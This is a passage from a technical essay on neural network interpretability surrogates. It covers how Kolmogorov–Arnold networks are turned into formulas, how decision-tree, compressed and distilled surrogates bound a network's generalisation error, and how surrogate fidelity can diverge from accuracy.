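The grid also limits where the curve can follow the data. Far enough outside it, all the bumps are zero, leaving only the SiLU term, whose shape the designer chose in advance. The inputs to hidden layers drift during training, so the software moves those grids from time to time. Erdmann and colleagues saw training become unstable when this happened. Rare extreme values stretch the grid until most of the data fall within a few intervals. To prevent this, Erdmann and colleagues took logarithms of the features most prone to extreme values before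 training.

### From a trained KAN to a formula

Liu and colleagues use data generated from f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) to show how a user who doesn't know the formula could find it with a KAN. The user starts with a network that has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves.

**Sparsity penalty.** Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the curves. The size of a curve is the average of |φ(x)| over the training inputs, and the penalty includes the total size of the curves in each layer. Liu and colleagues found that penalising size was not enough, so they added the entropy of each layer:

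S = −Σ p·log p, where p is one curve's share of the layer's total size

Suppose a layer has four curves of size 0.25 each. Its total size is 1 and its entropy is 1.39. If one curve has size 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the total size is still 1, but the entropy is only 0.17. The entropy term therefore favours a layer in which a few curves make up nearly all of the total size.

To prune the network, the software deletes each hidden node unless the largest curve entering it and the largest curve leaving it both have a size above a threshold, which is 0.01 by default. In the example, this removes four of the five hidden nodes and leaves three curves.

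The software draws each curve on its connection and fades the small ones. The user sees a sine wave on the connection from x, a parabola on the connection from y, and an exponential on the connection to the output.

A learned curve may be a shifted or stretched version of a familiar function. To test this, the software fits c·g(ax + b) + d to the curve for each candidate function g. It searches over values of a and b and finds c and d by linear regression. Users can choose g or ask the software to suggest candidates.

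To refit the network, the user replaces all three curves with the chosen functions and trains only their shifts and scales. The error falls to the computer's numerical precision, and the resulting formula is 1.0·exp(1.0y² + 1.0·sin(3.14x)).

This case is very favourable because Liu and colleagues knew that three familiar functions could represent the target exactly. The fall in error confirms the answer only because an exact formula exists. With real measurements, the error would stop falling once it reached the noise level in the data, and several formulas might fit about equally well.

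The learned curves are part of the KAN, but a formula that replaces them is a surrogate for it, so its fidelity has to be measured like that of any other surrogate. A correct formula also holds outside the spline grid, where the splines are uninformative, but an incorrect one gives equally definite values there.

### A test on simulated particle collisions

Erdmann and colleagues tried KANs on a more realistic problem from the Large Hadron Collider. The task was to separate events where a Higgs boson appears with a single top quark from events where it appears with a top quark and its antiparticle. They simulated 100,000 training events of each kind and described each event by 22 features, such as the number of jets (sprays of particles) and the directions particles travelled.

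Their simplest KAN had one layer. It adds 22 curves, one for each feature, and a sigmoid function converts the sum into a probability. For this model, statistical theory predicts roughly what the curves should look like. The log-likelihood ratio of a feature value is the logarithm of how many times more common the value is in one kind of event than in the other. If a certain number of jets is three times as common in single-top events, the ratio is log 3, or about 1.1. When the features are independent within each kind of event, the ratio for a whole event is the sum of the separate ratios:

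log[p(x_1, …, x_22 | single)/p(x_1, …, x_22 | pair)] = Σ_i log[p(x_i | single)/p(x_i | pair)]

A one-layer KAN computes a sum of exactly this form. Erdmann and colleagues plotted five of the learned curves beside ratios calculated directly from the training data, and the curves looked similar to the ratios. Ranking the features by the size of their curves also gave much the same order as two standard measures of feature importance. This is good evidence that the curves have a meaning, because the researchers could work out the expected shapes without the network.

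The match was imperfect because the features are correlated. For instance, the curve for the direction of one jet had a different scale from its log-likelihood ratio. If a dataset contained the same feature twice, the network could divide the ratio between the copies in different ways: all of it on one, half on each, or one and a half times the ratio on one and minus half the ratio on the other. These would all give the same outputs, but the last includes a curve that slopes in the opposite direction to the ratio.

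A single curve can also miss useful information. The combined momentum of the two photons has almost the same distribution in both kinds of event, so its log-likelihood ratio is nearly flat. Its correlations with other features differ between the two kinds, but a one-layer KAN cannot use this difference because it processes each feature separately.

The one-layer model classified 81.5% of validation events correctly, about 1.5 percentage points fewer than the larger KANs. Adding three hidden nodes gives each feature three curves, and these looked quite different from both the log-likelihood ratios and the one-layer curves. The size of a first-layer curve then no longer directly measures importance, because the next layer can amplify or cancel its effect. Erdmann and colleagues' widest two-layer model, with 45 hidden nodes and 1,035 curves, performed about as well as their best MLP, but they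 considered it too complex to interpret easily. The readable curves came from a model that could not combine features, and they don't show what the more accurate models had learned.

### Different curves with the same output

Even without correlated features, a KAN's outputs do not determine its curves. For positive x and y,

xy = exp(log x + log y) = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

The first version needs one hidden node, two logarithms and an exponential. The second version needs two hidden nodes, with straight lines in the first layer and parabolas in the second layer. Two KANs could each learn a different version from the same data and agree on every positive input, but someone reading their curves would describe the two networks very differently.

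In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) trained a KAN on the function sin(x)/x, using a type of KAN whose nodes can multiply as well as add. The network learned a set of curves that together reproduced the function accurately, but no short formula matched any of the active ones, even though it could have learned a sine curve and a 1/x curve and multiplied them. A KAN can therefore be accurate without learning recognisable curves.

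Matching the curves one at a time also lets a small error in one layer carry into the next. In the exp(sin(πx) + y²) example, if the formula fitted to the parabola is 0.1 too high at some value of y, the network's output will be about 10.5% too high there, even if the exponential is matched perfectly. Refitting all the shifts and scales together can reduce such errors, but only if the chosen functions have suitable shapes.

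In *Can KAN CANs?*, Thakolkaran, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the procedure on laws for rubber-like materials. They added noise to simulated measurements of a stretched plate and trained KANs on them to learn how much energy the material stores when it deforms. The inputs K_1 and K_2 measure changes of shape, and K_3 measures change of volume. They fitted a formula to each learned curve, then combined the formulas into one expression. Because they had generated the data from known laws, they could compare the recovered formulas with the correct ones.

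The simplest law was 0.5K_1 + 1.5K_3, and at the lower noise level the method recovered 0.5201K_1 + 1.4969K_3. For a law called Gent–Thomas, the true formula was

0.5K_1 + log(I_2/3) + 1.5K_3

where I_2 is another measure of shape, from which K_2 is calculated. The recovered formula gave K_1 a coefficient of 0.65, K_2 a coefficient of 0.03 and K_3 a coefficient of 0.44, and it added a logarithmic term:

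1.58·log(35.20·exp(0.69K_3) + 1)

The term that seems to make the energy depend logarithmically on volume change is almost a straight line. Its slope is between 1.06 and 1.09, so the total coefficient of K_3 is between 1.50 and 1.53, very close to the true value of 1.5. The real logarithmic term, which involves shape, is missing, and slightly larger contributions from K_1 and K_2 take its place. The network could not have learned this term because Thakolkaran and colleagues required every curve to rise and bend upwards, and the logarithm bends downwards as K_2 increases.

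Thakolkaran and colleagues report that the assembled formulas generally matched the KANs closely and sometimes fitted the true law slightly better at large deformations. In a few cases the formulas were worse than the KANs, which they attribute to the small library of candidate functions and to compounding errors. So a formula can predict well and still give the wrong impression of the mechanism.

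### Restricting the network in advance

The requirement that every curve rise and bend upwards came from physics, since materials that break it can behave unstably. It excluded the correct form of some laws, but KANs without it predicted energy and stress less accurately and sometimes gave the material negative stiffness. Researchers with reliable knowledge of the problem can rule out many of the alternative sets of curves before training.

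Researchers can also restrict a KAN's connections. In *Explainability by Design*, Pham, Chhibber and Kinnunen (2026) built a KAN that identifies which of 17 systems produced a piece of synthetic speech. Its inputs are the probabilities that the system used particular components, such as a certain type of waveform generator. It connects a component to a speech system only where the dataset's documentation links the two. The KAN reached 99.64% balanced accuracy (the average of the 17 per-system accuracies), and its importance scores were consistent with those from SHAP, a widely used method for measuring each input's contribution to a prediction.

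This keeps the KAN small and gives its inputs clear meanings, but it covers only the last stage of the system. An ordinary deep network converts the sound into component probabilities, and the curves do not explain how. The method also requires a list of the relevant components and their relationships, which is rarely available when the purpose is to discover what a network has learned.

### Fitting formulas during training

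Bagrow and Bongard try to avoid the problems of matching curves after training by including familiar functions in the network from the start. In their method, S2KAN, each connection has a dictionary of possible terms. The dictionary contains simple functions such as x, sin(x), 1/x and log|x|, polynomial and wave terms, and the usual spline. Each term has a gate, which is open if the network uses the term and closed otherwise.

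Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a switch that jumps between open and closed. During training, each gate therefore takes random values from 0 to 1, including exactly 0 and exactly 1, and the optimiser adjusts how likely it is to be open. After training, S2KAN keeps the terms whose gates have more than a 50% chance of being open. The training loss is

L = ½·log(mean squared error) + β·k·log(n)/(2n)

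where n is the number of training examples, k is the expected number of parameters the network keeps, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (The published version also adds a tiny constant to the mean squared error so that the logarithm stays finite.) With 800 examples and β = 1, each parameter adds about 0.0042 to the loss. Removing one lowers the loss if the mean squared error rises by less than about 0.8%. Removing a whole spline with 15 parameters is worthwhile if the error rises by less than about 13%. The network can therefore keep a spline where the dictionary has no good alternative.

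Bagrow and Bongard define symbolic fidelity as the share of active curves that a short expression can match within a set tolerance. This measures the fit to individual curves, unlike a surrogate's fidelity to a whole network. The table gives medians over 30 training runs for each dataset. A curve counts as matched if an expression with at most two terms reproduces it with an R² of at least 0.99.

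| Dataset | Model | Test R² | Parameters | Curves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | KAN | 0.911 | 450 | 39.3% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 104 | 84.3% |
| Concrete strength | KAN | 0.915 | 6,720 | 61.5% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 76 | 90.3% |
| Power plant output | KAN | 0.932 | 375 | 51.0% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 37 | 92.6% |
| Superconductor temperature | KAN | 0.696 | 450 | 19.3% |
| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 61 | 55.6% |

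S2KAN produced much smaller networks with more recognisable curves, but they were modestly less accurate on two of the four datasets. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that the comparison of curves somewhat favours S2KAN, because they tested the curves against functions that overlap with the dictionary used in training. Even if every curve has a short formula, the complete expression may be too long to understand. For example, the model trained on the concrete dataset kept 61 active curves.

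A high score also doesn't mean that the network has learned the right function. One of Bagrow and Bongard's benchmark tasks was to learn sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1. In the largest of their three network designs, two-term expressions matched all the active curves in the median S2KAN run, even at a stricter tolerance, but the median test R² was 0.80. The ordinary KAN had an R² of 1.00, although only 12.5% of its curves were matched.

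The result was similar for a simulated ecosystem of three species whose populations vary chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in the starting numbers grow over time. With β = 1, short expressions matched nearly all of S2KAN's curves, but its error in predicting the next step was about five times that of the ordinary KAN. In the median run, small differences no longer grew, so the model had lost the chaotic behaviour. A weaker penalty reduced the error and usually preserved more of the chaos, though results varied between runs.

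Projective KAN (Poole and colleagues, 2026) keeps the splines and uses a penalty to push them towards shapes that simple formulas can match. Bagrow and Bongard suggest combining this approach with their own, partly because functions such as 1/x and log x can produce extreme values and destabilise training.

On the concrete data, test error alone would have favoured the model that more often got the effect of ageing wrong. Concrete normally gains strength as it ages, quickly at first and then more slowly. Bagrow and Bongard took 181 recipes, varied only the age within the recorded range, and looked for predicted falls in strength of more than 1 megapascal (MPa). In the median run, the ordinary KAN predicted such a fall for 63.5% of recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN. Yet the ordinary KAN had the lower test error, at 4.90 MPa against 5.27 MPa.

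This check doesn't require readable curves, because it only involves changing an input and looking at the output. The two methods also used different losses and penalties, so the improvement may have come from the smaller size of the S2KAN models rather than from their familiar functions. The curves are more useful for showing how a model produces its response. In one S2KAN model, Bagrow and Bongard traced 14.2 of the 24.7 MPa in strength that a recipe gained between day 3 and day 365 to a single hidden node. The largest contribution came from a curve that combined a straight line with two wave terms, all functions of the logarithm of age. Over that year the curve rises and levels off, though the wave terms might lead a reader to think that the strength of concrete rises and falls periodically. Nothing in the formula ensures that the curve will keep the same pattern at greater ages.

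## Can a faithful surrogate guarantee that a network generalises?

A surrogate that rarely disagrees with a network can help prove an upper limit on the network's error. A large network has so many parameters that its error is hard to bound directly, but the error of a small decision tree is easy to bound. If the tree has a low error rate and agrees with the network on nearly all new inputs, the network must have a low error rate too.

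### The disagreement inequality

Let f(x) be the network's label for an input x, g(x) the surrogate's label and y the true label. When the network is wrong, either the surrogate gives the same wrong label or the two models disagree. Therefore

P(f(x) ≠ y) ≤ P(g(x) ≠ y) + P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

The network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. This holds for any two classifiers, however they were trained, as long as all three rates are taken over the same distribution of inputs.

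The disagreement rate is one minus the surrogate's fidelity, so a researcher can measure it without labels, on inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the surrogate.

The surrogate's error does require labels. It also requires some allowance for overfitting. Suppose the researcher decides in advance to consider only trees from a finite class G. For a single tree chosen before seeing the n training examples, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) says that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens for at least one tree in the class is therefore at most |G|·e^(−2nε²), where |G| is the number of trees. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every tree in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

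true error of g ≤ training error of g + √[(ln|G| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

Because the bound covers every tree, the researcher can choose one after seeing the data, including by fitting it to the network's outputs.

### A worked example

Consider a two-class task with 20 yes/no features and trees with 16 leaves. Each tree has 15 tests. There are 9,694,845 ways to arrange 15 tests in a tree, 20^15 ways to assign features to them and 2^16 ways to label the leaves. That makes about 2.1 × 10^31 trees, and the natural logarithm of this number is only 72.1. With 10,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the complexity term is

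√[(72.1 + 3.0)/20,000] = 0.061

Suppose the tree misclassifies 8% of the labelled examples and disagrees with the network on 3% of fresh inputs. The network's error is then at most 8 + 6.1 + 3 = 17.1%, before allowing for sampling error in the disagreement rate.

If the 3% disagreement rate came from 150 disagreements in 5,000 fresh inputs, the true rate is at most about 3.4% with 95% confidence, which raises the bound to about 17.5%. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of failing, so the combined guarantee holds with at least 90% confidence.

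This calculation assumes that the 5,000 inputs did not influence the choice of tree. If the researcher fitted the tree to the network's outputs on those same inputs, it might match the network there partly by chance. The formula for the whole class would still apply, but the allowance for 5,000 inputs would be 8.7 points instead of about 0.4. The researcher can avoid this larger allowance by fitting the tree on some unlabelled inputs and measuring disagreement on others.

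Larger trees can match the network better, but they have larger complexity terms. In this example, the term is 12.6 points for trees with 64 leaves and 25.4 points for trees with 256. Moving from 16 to 64 leaves improves the bound only if training error and disagreement together fall by more than about 6.5 points. A ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as a tree that never disagrees with it, but this tree usually has far too many leaves for this approach to give an error bound below 100%.

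### Why a valid bound can be loose

The inequality treats every disagreement as a possible error by the network, even though the network may be the one that is right. In a two-class task, let r be the share of inputs on which only the network is right, and w the share on which only the surrogate is right. Then

network's error = surrogate's error + w − r

The disagreement rate is w + r, so the bound exceeds the network's true error by 2r, even with unlimited data. It is exact only if the network is wrong whenever the models disagree.

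Researchers often use a neural network because it is more accurate than a tree, so r is larger than w. In Craven and Shavlik's promoter task, the TREPAN tree had a test error of 12.4% and disagreed with the network on 14.3% of test examples. These add up to 26.7%, nearly three times the network's actual test error of 9.4%.

The complexity term can also be too large. Counting trees treats all trees of the same size alike, although one of them may send nearly all its inputs to a single leaf. Golea, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Generalization in Decision Trees and DNF* (1997), replaced the number of leaves N with an effective number:

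N_eff = N·[1 − Σ(P_i − 1/N)²]

where P_i is the share of training examples that reach leaf i. If 16 leaves each receive the same share, N_eff is 16. If one leaf receives 97% and the others 0.2% each, N_eff is about 1.9, because a much smaller tree would do nearly the same job. Golea and colleagues proved that, for trees with no training errors, the true error is at most a constant times

√(N_eff · V · log²m · log d / m)

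where m is the number of training examples, d is the maximum depth and V measures the complexity of the tests. They do not give the constant, so this result cannot replace the 6.1 points in the example with a smaller figure.

Using the effective number of leaves doesn't help with exact trees either. An exact tree for a network with 40 hidden units can have 1.1 trillion leaves. Even if 99% of the training examples reached one of those leaves and the rest were spread thinly over the others, the effective number would still be about 22 billion.

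### Bounds from compressed networks

The same counting argument works for surrogates that are themselves neural networks. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) consider a large network whose outputs on the training set are close to those of a compressed version. If the compressed network has q parameters, each with r possible values, there are r^q such networks, so q·ln r takes the place of ln|G|. For example, 1,000 parameters with 16 possible values each would give a complexity term of about 17 points for 50,000 training examples.

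Compression is possible because trained networks tolerate noise. When Arora and colleagues added noise to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a standard image network, the noise's relative effect shrank rapidly in later layers. Their algorithm replaces each layer's weights with an approximation built from random matrices. These matrices are drawn before anyone sees the training data, so they do not count towards q. The approximation's errors resemble random noise, and later layers reduce them.

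The savings varied greatly between layers of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. Layer 12 has about 2.36 million parameters, but its effective number was only about 23,000. Layer 6 has about 590,000 parameters, but its effective number was about 3.5 million, so the method did not compress it at all. The seven layers that Arora and colleagues list total about 4.2 million effective parameters, compared with 50,000 training images. The resulting bound would be far above 100%, even though their calculation leaves out constants, logarithms and the effect of depth. It was still a large improvement on earlier bounds of this type, the best of which was about 10^15.

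The bound did follow generalisation to some extent. It kept falling after training error had almost reached zero, while test error was still improving, though it fell by less than test error did. Arora and colleagues also compared two AlexNets, an older type of image network, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The network trained on true labels had 77% validation accuracy, compared with 10% for the other, and was more resistant to noise by their measures. Because this comparison is extreme, it provides little evidence about whether the bound could distinguish between two ordinary networks.

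Their theorem also leaves out the disagreement term, so it bounds only the compressed network's error. The original and compressed networks are known to match on the training set, but they could differ on new inputs. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended these bounds to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

### Bounds from distilled networks

Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, also transfer a bound from a simpler network back to the original. They take a network f and train another network g of the same architecture to reproduce its outputs, while penalising g's complexity more and more heavily. They measure the distance Φ(f, g) by converting each network's scores into probabilities, adding the absolute differences over all the classes, and averaging over many inputs. The main part of the bound is

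error of f ≤ 2κ·Φ(f, g) + 2 × (average over the training set of 1 − p) + complexity terms

where p is the probability that g gives to the true label. The factor of 2 in the second term appears because a classifier that chooses a wrong label gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2. So 2(1 − p) is at least 1 for every error.

Hsu and colleagues estimate Φ on artificial inputs, half drawn uniformly from the whole input space and half made by adding noise to training examples. The original network's complexity still appears in the bound, but generating more artificial inputs makes that term smaller. The factor κ, which is the largest ratio of the density of real inputs to the density of artificial ones, allows for the difference between the two.

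Under Hsu and colleagues' assumptions, κ approaches 4 as the training set size n grows. Even if κ were 4, an average distance of 0.05 between the networks' probabilities would add 40 percentage points to the bound. For images, κ approaches 4 very slowly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the correction to κ shrinks at best in proportion to n^(−1/3,074), which is still 0.996 when n is 50,000. Using real unlabelled inputs would avoid this problem, an option Hsu and colleagues mention but do not pursue.

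In their experiments, a small residual network had test errors of 0.8% on MNIST and 6.7% on CIFAR-10. Standard techniques bounded its generalisation gap at about 10^15, while the observed gap was about 0.1. Distillation reduced the bound by a factor of nearly 10^10 with hardly any change in training or test error, but the resulting bound of roughly 10^5 is still vacuous.

Distillation did remove a misleading effect of network width. Hsu and colleagues trained networks of width 64, 256 and 1,024 on MNIST, with similar test errors. For each network, they measured the margins, or how far the score for the true label exceeded the next highest score, and divided them by the network's complexity. These scaled margins differed greatly between widths before distillation but were almost the same afterwards. So calculating a bound from a surrogate might make it better at comparing networks, even if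 it is still useless as an error rate.

A more recent theorem in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) works in the opposite direction, bounding the generalisation gap of the student (the distilled network) using the gap of its teacher (the original network) and a measure of how much their training processes differ. The bound is useful to someone who plans to deploy the student, but it doesn't guarantee that the teacher generalises.

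### Bounds low enough to be informative

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, obtained much lower bounds by measuring disagreement on real inputs that neither network had trained on. Their networks had test errors of 0.50% on MNIST and 5.84% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the bounds on those errors for several types of surrogate. Each theorem holds with 99% confidence.

| How the surrogate was obtained | MNIST bound | CIFAR-10 bound |
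|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressing a small set of added weights | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Training on a subset chosen by the algorithm | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Learning a distribution over weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |

For the same networks, a bound based on the size of the weights was more than 100 million per cent on MNIST and far higher on CIFAR-10.

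The remaining looseness in the CIFAR-10 bound comes mainly from using a compressed surrogate that is less accurate than the network and counting all its disagreements against the network. The surrogate's test error was 14.95% and the bound on its error was 20.15%, so the complexity term and related allowances added only about 5 points. The disagreement term added another 15 points. In total, the bound exceeded the network's test error by 29 points, of which about 24 came from the surrogate's lower accuracy and the disagreements. Sampling error accounts for less than one point. A more accurate surrogate that agreed with the network more often would therefore help much more than a tighter theorem about the surrogate.

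None of these surrogates is readable. The compressed one takes up about 30 bytes, but that counts only the adjustment to a full image network that Bazinet and colleagues had already trained on half of the data. The bound can ignore the rest of the network because its weights were fixed before the adjustment began. In these theorems, a model is "simple" if few choices depended on the data used to calculate the bound, so a simple model can still be impossible for a person to follow.

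The lowest bounds did not depend on the surrogate's simplicity, because Bazinet and colleagues trained it on a random part of the labelled data and measured its error on the rest. A decision tree trained on the true labels of a random subset could be tested in the same way. This would not work for a tree extracted from a network that had trained on the remaining labels, because the network's outputs would pass information about those labels to the tree. If the network had not trained on them, the researcher could test the network on them directly and would not need a tree. Extracted trees therefore need a bound that covers the whole class of trees, such as the one in the worked example.

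Bazinet and colleagues also fitted surrogates directly to the outputs of two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010. These bounds are relatively loose partly because they count the surrogate's complexity twice, once for its error and once for its disagreement with the network on the inputs used to fit the surrogate.

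Measuring disagreement works best for deciding whether one model can replace another. The difference between two models' errors can never exceed their disagreement rate, whatever their complexity. Bazinet and colleagues could guarantee that storing each weight of DistilBERT and GPT-2 in only 4 bits changed either model's error by at most about 2 percentage points, although neither 4-bit version was simple enough for a useful bound on its own error.

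### Proofs built from an interpretation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a readable account of a network to prove how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to find the largest of four integers, each from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

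The researchers found that each network's attention mechanism gave about 3.4 times more weight to an integer than to the next smaller integer. The network then copied the integers that received the most weight, so it nearly always output the largest one. This account leaves out the order of the integers and several small effects elsewhere in the network.

A proof must allow for whatever the account leaves out, so Gross and colleagues assume that the unexplained parts take the values that would harm accuracy most. Proofs that rely more on the account need less calculation, but these assumptions make their bounds worse. The table gives averages for four of their 102 proof strategies.

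| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different integers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full account of the network | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case estimates | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on the larger set of sequences that combine them. Checking only the simple sequences reduces the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points.

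The difference between the last two rows comes from how the proof combines separate worst cases. One part of the network may have its worst case when the largest integer is 10, and another when it is 50. Adding these worst cases gives a total that no actual input could produce. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the part of one quantity that depends only on the shared integer into the other before finding the worst case.

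More faithful interpretations led to tighter bounds. One approximation assumes that the network's attention follows a single pattern, in which larger integers receive more weight. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were usually tighter for networks that followed this pattern more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance explained 41% of the variation in tightness. However, nearly all the networks had almost perfect accuracy, so the result concerns how much a researcher could prove about each one. It does not show that networks with more faithful interpretations generalise better.

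These proofs need no confidence level because they cover every possible input rather than a sample. But they require an exact definition of the right answer and of how common each input is. Both are easy to define for finding the largest of four integers, but nobody has an exact definition of either for recognising cats in photographs.

Approximation errors would be another problem in larger networks. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of the weight matrices separately, each approximation had a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) has since proposed compact proofs as a general way to grade interpretations, because a good interpretation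 should give a tight bound with little calculation.

### High fidelity can lose the accuracy

For numerical predictions, a high fidelity score allows a large difference in accuracy. Jackson Eshbaugh tested this in *Faithful to What?* (2025) with a measure he calls the linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − mean[(f(x) − g(x))²] / variance of f(x)

Here g is the weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, that best matches the network f. The score is therefore the R² of a linear surrogate against the network's outputs. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. The network had an R² of 0.98 on the true values and a linearity score of −0.01, as expected, since no straight line fits this curve.

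The table gives the full results for the insurance network mentioned earlier.

| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear surrogate against the network | 0.92 |
| Network against true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted directly, against true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate against true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate did worse than even a linear model that had never used the network.

The triangle inequality explains why this is possible. Root-mean-square (RMS) error behaves like a distance, so

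RMS(g − y) ≤ RMS(f − y) + RMS(f − g)

In units of the standard deviation of the true costs, the network's RMS error is √(1 − 0.87) = 0.36. If its predictions vary about as much as the true costs do, the RMS difference between the network's and the surrogate's predictions is √(1 − 0.92) = 0.28. A fidelity of 0.92 is therefore compatible with a surrogate RMS error anywhere from 0.08 (an R² of 0.99) to 0.64 (an R² of 0.59).

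The inequality also bounds the network's error, given the surrogate's. The surrogate's RMS error was √(1 − 0.67) = 0.57. Adding 0.28 gives 0.86 (summed before rounding), so from these two figures we could guarantee only that the network's R² was at least 0.27, when it was actually 0.87.

However, the surrogate may not have been the best possible linear fit. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits and all the scores came from the same data, the surrogate's squared error would exceed the other linear model's by the amount that a linear correction could remove from the network's. That difference is 0.33 − 0.22 = 0.11 of the variance in costs, and the network's total error is 0.13. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems unlikely. Some of the surrogate's extra error probably came from imperfect fitting or from differences between the training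 and test data. The triangle inequality still holds, but the experiment may exaggerate how much accuracy a well-fitted surrogate would lose.

Eshbaugh also tested a change in the inputs. He trained a network with one hidden layer to predict California house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. He then evaluated the network and its linear surrogate on the lowest and highest 10%.

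| Income group | Linearity score | Network's RMS error | Surrogate's RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest income group, the network's error was 79% higher than in the middle group, but fidelity was almost the same. In the lowest group, fidelity fell by more than half, while the network's error rose by only 6%. Anyone using low fidelity as a warning would have flagged the lowest group and missed the much larger loss of accuracy in the highest. These results come from one dataset and one simple type of surrogate, and the linearity score also depends on how much the network's outputs vary within each group.

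The disagreement inequality doesn't solve this problem. For a classifier, a researcher could measure disagreement again on unlabelled inputs from the new group, but the bound also depends on the surrogate's error in that group, and measuring that error requires labels.

### How closely can one network copy another?

The guarantees above depend on low disagreement between the surrogate and the network, which can be hard to achieve even with a very flexible surrogate. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained student networks to copy teachers of the same architecture, so the students could in principle match their teachers perfectly by learning the same weights.

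A small network trained on only 200 MNIST images had a test accuracy of about 85%. With enough additional images for distillation, a student distilled from it agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. For a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), agreement stayed below 80% even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the distillation data.

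They traced most of the problem to optimisation. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images used for distillation after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were 37.5% the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights, but not when the teacher's share was 25% or less. So a good copy existed, but ordinary training failed to find it. On test images, agreement was about 77%, so a bound on the teacher's error based on such a student would have to add about 23 percentage points for disagreement.

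Higher fidelity didn't always make the student more accurate. When a ResNet-56 student learned from a single ResNet-56 teacher, more distillation data raised their agreement but lowered the student's test accuracy, because the student had been outperforming the teacher and now copied it more closely. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly with fidelity. In another experiment, students trained on the teacher's own training images were more accurate than students trained on unseen images, but their predictions matched the teacher's less often.

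Two models also agree more when both are accurate. Stanton and colleagues consider independent models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, although none has copied another. To separate copying from shared accuracy, they also trained students on a different, independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. The disagreement inequality holds whatever the reason for the agreement, but the reason matters for interpretation because of the Rashomon effect.

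Later studies have found different relationships between fidelity and the student's performance. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation on small image datasets, though agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and student performance. All these experiments relate fidelity to the student's accuracy, so they do not test whether fidelity predicts the teacher's generalisation.

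## Do the properties of a surrogate track the generalisation gap?

A surrogate that gives no useful bound on a network's error might still have a measurable property that rises and falls with the generalisation gap. Researchers have studied the smoothness of a fitted statistical model, the length of the paths through a fitted decision tree, and the shape of the boundary between two classes. The smoothness results are the most direct evidence because they compare a readable property of a surrogate with measured generalisation gaps.

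### What a Gaussian process describes

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks*, used Gaussian processes as surrogates. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its main ingredient is a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. For the generalisation experiments, they chose the Matérn kernel:

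k(x, x′) = θ_0·(1 + √5·r + 5r²/3)·exp(−√5·r), where r² = Σ_d (x_d − x′_d)²/θ_d²

(The paper's version has an extra factor of 5 in the exponent, apparently a misprint.) The parameter θ_0 sets the overall size of the variation, and θ_d is the lengthscale of feature d, which is roughly how far the feature has to change before the function's value changes much. If two inputs differ by one unit in a single feature and that feature's lengthscale is 10, the function's values at the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, so the feature hardly matters over that distance. The correlation is 0.52 with a lengthscale of 1 and below 0.001 with a lengthscale of 0.2.

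A fitted kernel has one number per feature, and Li and colleagues call this list of numbers its lengthscale profile. The profile shows which features a function responds to and how abruptly, but not which ones the function combines.

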